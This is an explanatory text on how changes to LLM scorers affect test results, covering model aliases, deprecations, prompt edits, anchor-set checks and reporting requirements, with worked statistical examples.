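Providers often offer both dated snapshots and undated names, called *aliases*, which they can later point to a different snapshot. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the model behind the alias "chat-latest" changed on June 24, 2026, and again on October 7. A tester who used that alias from May to November would have had at least three different scorers. OpenAI recommends using its other models in production instead of this alias.

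Vera Pichardo's survey-data study used a dated name for one scorer, "claude-haiku-4-5-20251001", and an undated name for the other, "gpt-4o", which the paper describes as an alias for OpenAI's latest snapshot. The calls ran from January to February 2026, and a later researcher can't tell from the alias alone which GPT-4o snapshot produced the scores.

Concern about this goes back at least to 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found large differences on the same tasks. More recent studies have measured what a new version does to scores. Sunkavalli had successive models mark the same Brazilian essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000:

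| Change of scorer | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 mid-year would have seen its average score fall by 133 points without any change in the pupils' writing. The drop would have been hard to detect from the correlation with human scores, which stayed between 0.47 and 0.56 for all twelve models in the study. All the models ran on one hosting platform, so its software may have caused some of each shift.

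In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of open-weight models score machine learning research proposals. They used fixed copies of the models, which removed that uncertainty about the model itself. Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5, which counts against the common belief that newer models are always stricter.

The other two changes were hard to see from the average. Gemma 4 scored ordinary proposals about the same as Gemma 3 on average, but it was stricter on weak proposals by 0.80 standard deviations and more lenient on strong ones by 0.43. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, so a tester who read only the comments might not have noticed that the scores had become useless.

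### When the provider withdraws the model

A dated name protects the tester from silent changes while the snapshot is available. Private DevOps' *The change, and the date that matters* reports that OpenAI will remove six dated snapshots, including the original GPT-5, on December 11, 2026, six months after notifying developers. Requests for those snapshots will then return an error, so the tester is unlikely to miss the removal.

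Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a model is retired. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic gave 60 days' notice that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 from its own service on January 22, 2027. Opus 4.5 was one of the three judges in Petri 2.0, so after that date nobody will be able to reproduce those scores through Anthropic's service. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists limits on research among the downsides of retiring models. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and hopes to make past models available again, but neither gives researchers access to a retired scorer in the near term.

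Lin sensibly tells researchers to select an exact version, and gives "gpt-4-0125-preview" as an example. OpenAI shut down that snapshot on March 26, 2026, according to a user's reply to *Deprecation notice* on the company's developer forum. The same user also found "gpt-4-turbo", the name Suthaharan and colleagues give for their scorer, on the list of models to shut down in 2026.

A model can also be withdrawn during a study. In the interview experiment by Su and colleagues, DeepSeek withdrew the interviewer, DeepSeek-R1, from its service after the first group of participants, so DeepSeek-V4 interviewed the second. This doesn't affect the comparison of adaptive and fixed follow-ups, which used only the second group. But if the two groups differ, there is no way to tell whether the interviewer or the participants caused the difference. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 after it had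 marked the Portuguese essays but before it could mark the English ones.

### Edits to the prompt or rubric

The tester controls the prompt, so changes to it are the easiest to avoid, but they can affect scores more than a new model does. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compared the two kinds of change on summaries and chatbot responses that people had already rated. Replacing one Gemini model with another raised the average score for the summaries' overall quality by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping the original model but telling it to be stricter, for instance to "reserve 4 for flawless work", lowered the average by 0.23.

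That edit was meant to change the scores, but edits that only reorganise or reword a prompt can change them too. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found that changing a prompt's structure moved one scorer's agreement with the reference marks by more than five percentage points, while changing the scorer's temperature moved it by at most 0.6. The effect of structure differed for other combinations of models. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the essay rubric, the models' order from most lenient to strictest stayed nearly the same in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but not in English (0.56).

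Any edit, including the rewording that made MAAC's items more consistent, therefore creates a new version of the instrument. The tester should give each new version a number and check it as carefully as they would check a new model.

### Checking a new version with an anchor set

An *anchor set* is a collection of stored answers that the tester rescores with each new version of the instrument. The answers stay the same, so if their scores move by more than random variation would explain, the instrument has changed.

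Suppose 200 stored answers average 3.40 under the old version and 3.55 under the new one. The tester subtracts each answer's old score from its new score. The differences average 0.15, and suppose their standard deviation is 0.6. The standard error is

0.6 ÷ √200 = 0.042

and the 95% confidence interval is 0.15 ± 1.96 × 0.042, or 0.07 to 0.23. The new version is more lenient on answers like these. If the shift is about the same for weak and strong answers, the tester can subtract 0.15 from new scores to compare them with old ones.

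Scoring the same answers with both versions makes the check much more precise. If the tester instead scored 200 answers with the old version and a different 200 with the new one, and the scores had a standard deviation of 1, the interval would run from −0.05 to 0.35, so the shift could easily be due to chance.

The anchor set must be large enough to detect the smallest shift that matters. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change between the two Opus versions took about 100 essays.

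The anchors also have to resemble the answers the test will receive. Zhang and Yang found that GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on their 48 anchors but by 0.73 on a larger set of ordinary proposals. With Gemma, the anchors instead exaggerated the shift. A random sample of real answers is safer than a set built to contain obvious successes and failures.

Zhang and Yang recommend checking more than the average. If the new version gives most anchors the same score, the tester shouldn't use it. If it changes the order of the answers by more than a rerun of the old version would, the tester has to rescore the old answers, because no adjustment to the old scores can recover the new order. Adjusting the scores is enough only when the whole scale has moved. The comparison with a rerun matters because some reordering happens even when the version stays the same. When Zhang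 and Yang selected the top 30% of proposals, changing the version altered the selection by 12 to 35 percentage points more than rerunning the same version did. They set their exact thresholds after seeing some of the data, so other testers shouldn't treat those thresholds as established.

Some testers monitor a scorer continuously by mixing anchors in with new answers. If the scores of the anchors fall, the scorer has probably changed, and if only the scores of new answers fall, the examinee probably has. But a tester who runs an ordinary significance test after every anchor will eventually get a false alarm. In Li's simulations with chatbot responses, this happened in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. Li's method limits the chance of any false alarm over the whole run, and 3% of runs had one. With 200 anchors and frequent checks, the method detected a change from one Gemini model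 to another in all 60 runs, but with 50 anchors and rarer checks it detected the change in only four.

If people have marked the anchors too, the tester can see which version agrees better with their marks. The tester should reuse those marks for every version rather than collect new ones, because people's standards also drift. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analysed votes from people comparing pairs of AI answers. For 17 of 18 models that had not changed, the share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly, and the average rise across the 18 was 1.40 percentage points a month. Adjusting for the trend in pairs of other unchanged models reduced the average rise to 0.19 points, so most of the models' apparent decline came from a change in the voters.

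### When the examinee and scorer change together

Developers often use their newest model as the scorer, so a new release may replace the examinee and the scorer at once. To separate the two changes, the tester has both scorers mark both sets of answers. Here is an invented example, using the same anchor scores as before:

| | Old model's answers | New model's answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
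| Old scorer | 3.40 | 3.60 | 0.20 |
| New scorer | 3.55 | 3.90 | 0.35 |
| Difference | 0.15 | 0.30 | |

Somebody who only compared the old model under the old scorer with the new model under the new scorer would report a gain of 3.90 − 3.40 = 0.50. That gain has three parts:

- The new answers score 0.20 higher under the old scorer.
- The new scorer gives the old answers 0.15 more.
- The remaining 0.15 is an *interaction*, because the new scorer sees a larger difference between the two sets of answers than the old one did (0.35 − 0.20).

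The interaction could come from self-preference, since the new scorer may favour answers written in its own style. It could also arise because the new answers contain improvements that the old scorer was too weak to detect. Or the new scorer may simply spread its marks more widely, which would exaggerate the difference between any good and bad answers.

The four averages can't distinguish these explanations, but human marks for a random sample of both sets would help. If the gain in human marks is about 0.35, the new scorer is probably judging more finely. If it is about 0.20, the new scorer is probably favouring the new answers or stretching the scale. The tester can check for stretching by having both scorers mark good and bad answers from an unrelated model.

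The interaction is also less certain than the shift on the anchors. Suppose each set has 200 answers, and the differences between the two scorers' marks have a standard deviation of 0.6 in both sets. If the two sets of differences are independent, the interaction has a standard error of √(0.042² + 0.042²) = 0.06 and a 95% interval of about 0.03 to 0.27, so it is probably real but could be too small to matter.

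The tester has to do all this while the old scorer is still available. Without it, the tester can't obtain the 3.60, and the smallest gain they can report is the new scorer's 0.35, which includes the interaction. A notice period of 60 days is enough time to score the new answers with the old version if the new examinee is ready before the old scorer is retired.

### What a report has to record

Lin's checklist for research with language models includes the provider, model, version, date of use, settings, exact prompts, raw outputs and code. For an instrument that others will use again, a fuller record would contain:

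- **The scorer:** its full dated identifier, the service that ran it, and the dates of the first and last calls.
- **The settings:** temperature, reasoning effort, any limit on output length, the number of runs and how the tester combined them.
- **The instructions:** the complete prompt and rubric with a version number, any marked examples, and the code that extracts a mark from the output.
- **The items:** their exact wording, the selection rule, their difficulties and other properties in an adaptive test, and the sequence that each examinee received.
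- **The results:** every answer and every raw output, including refusals and outputs that the code couldn't read.
- **The anchors:** the stored answers, their scores under each version, and any correction that the tester applied.

If another model was the examinee, interviewer or item writer, it needs to be documented with the same details as the scorer. Suthaharan and colleagues saved GPT-4's explanations along with its scores and shared their data and code, so other researchers can score the same descriptions with a different model and see whether the conclusions hold, even if the original scorer is no longer available. If answers are too private to publish, the tester can at least keep them securely and rescore them on request.

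### What open weights solve

A tester can download and keep the weights of an open-weight model. Nobody can then change or withdraw the scorer, and other researchers can check that they have an identical copy. C-test ONE uses open-weight reference models for this reason. But the tester has to run the copy, because a company that hosts an open-weight model can still replace it or change the software around it.

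The same weights can produce different scores. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that batch size and the number and version of graphics processors can all change a model's output. Methods like Thinking Machines Lab's remove the effect of batch size, but the lab notes that different hardware or software may still produce different numbers. The report should therefore also give the hardware, software version and numerical precision.

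Keeping the scorer fixed also preserves its faults. Mistral Small 3.2 has open weights, so anybody can reproduce its scores, but those scores are nearly constant. Over several years, a fixed scorer may also become much weaker than the models it tests, and Kim and colleagues found that judges underrate models stronger than themselves. The tester will then need a newer scorer, but if the old one has open weights, it can still score the new answers.
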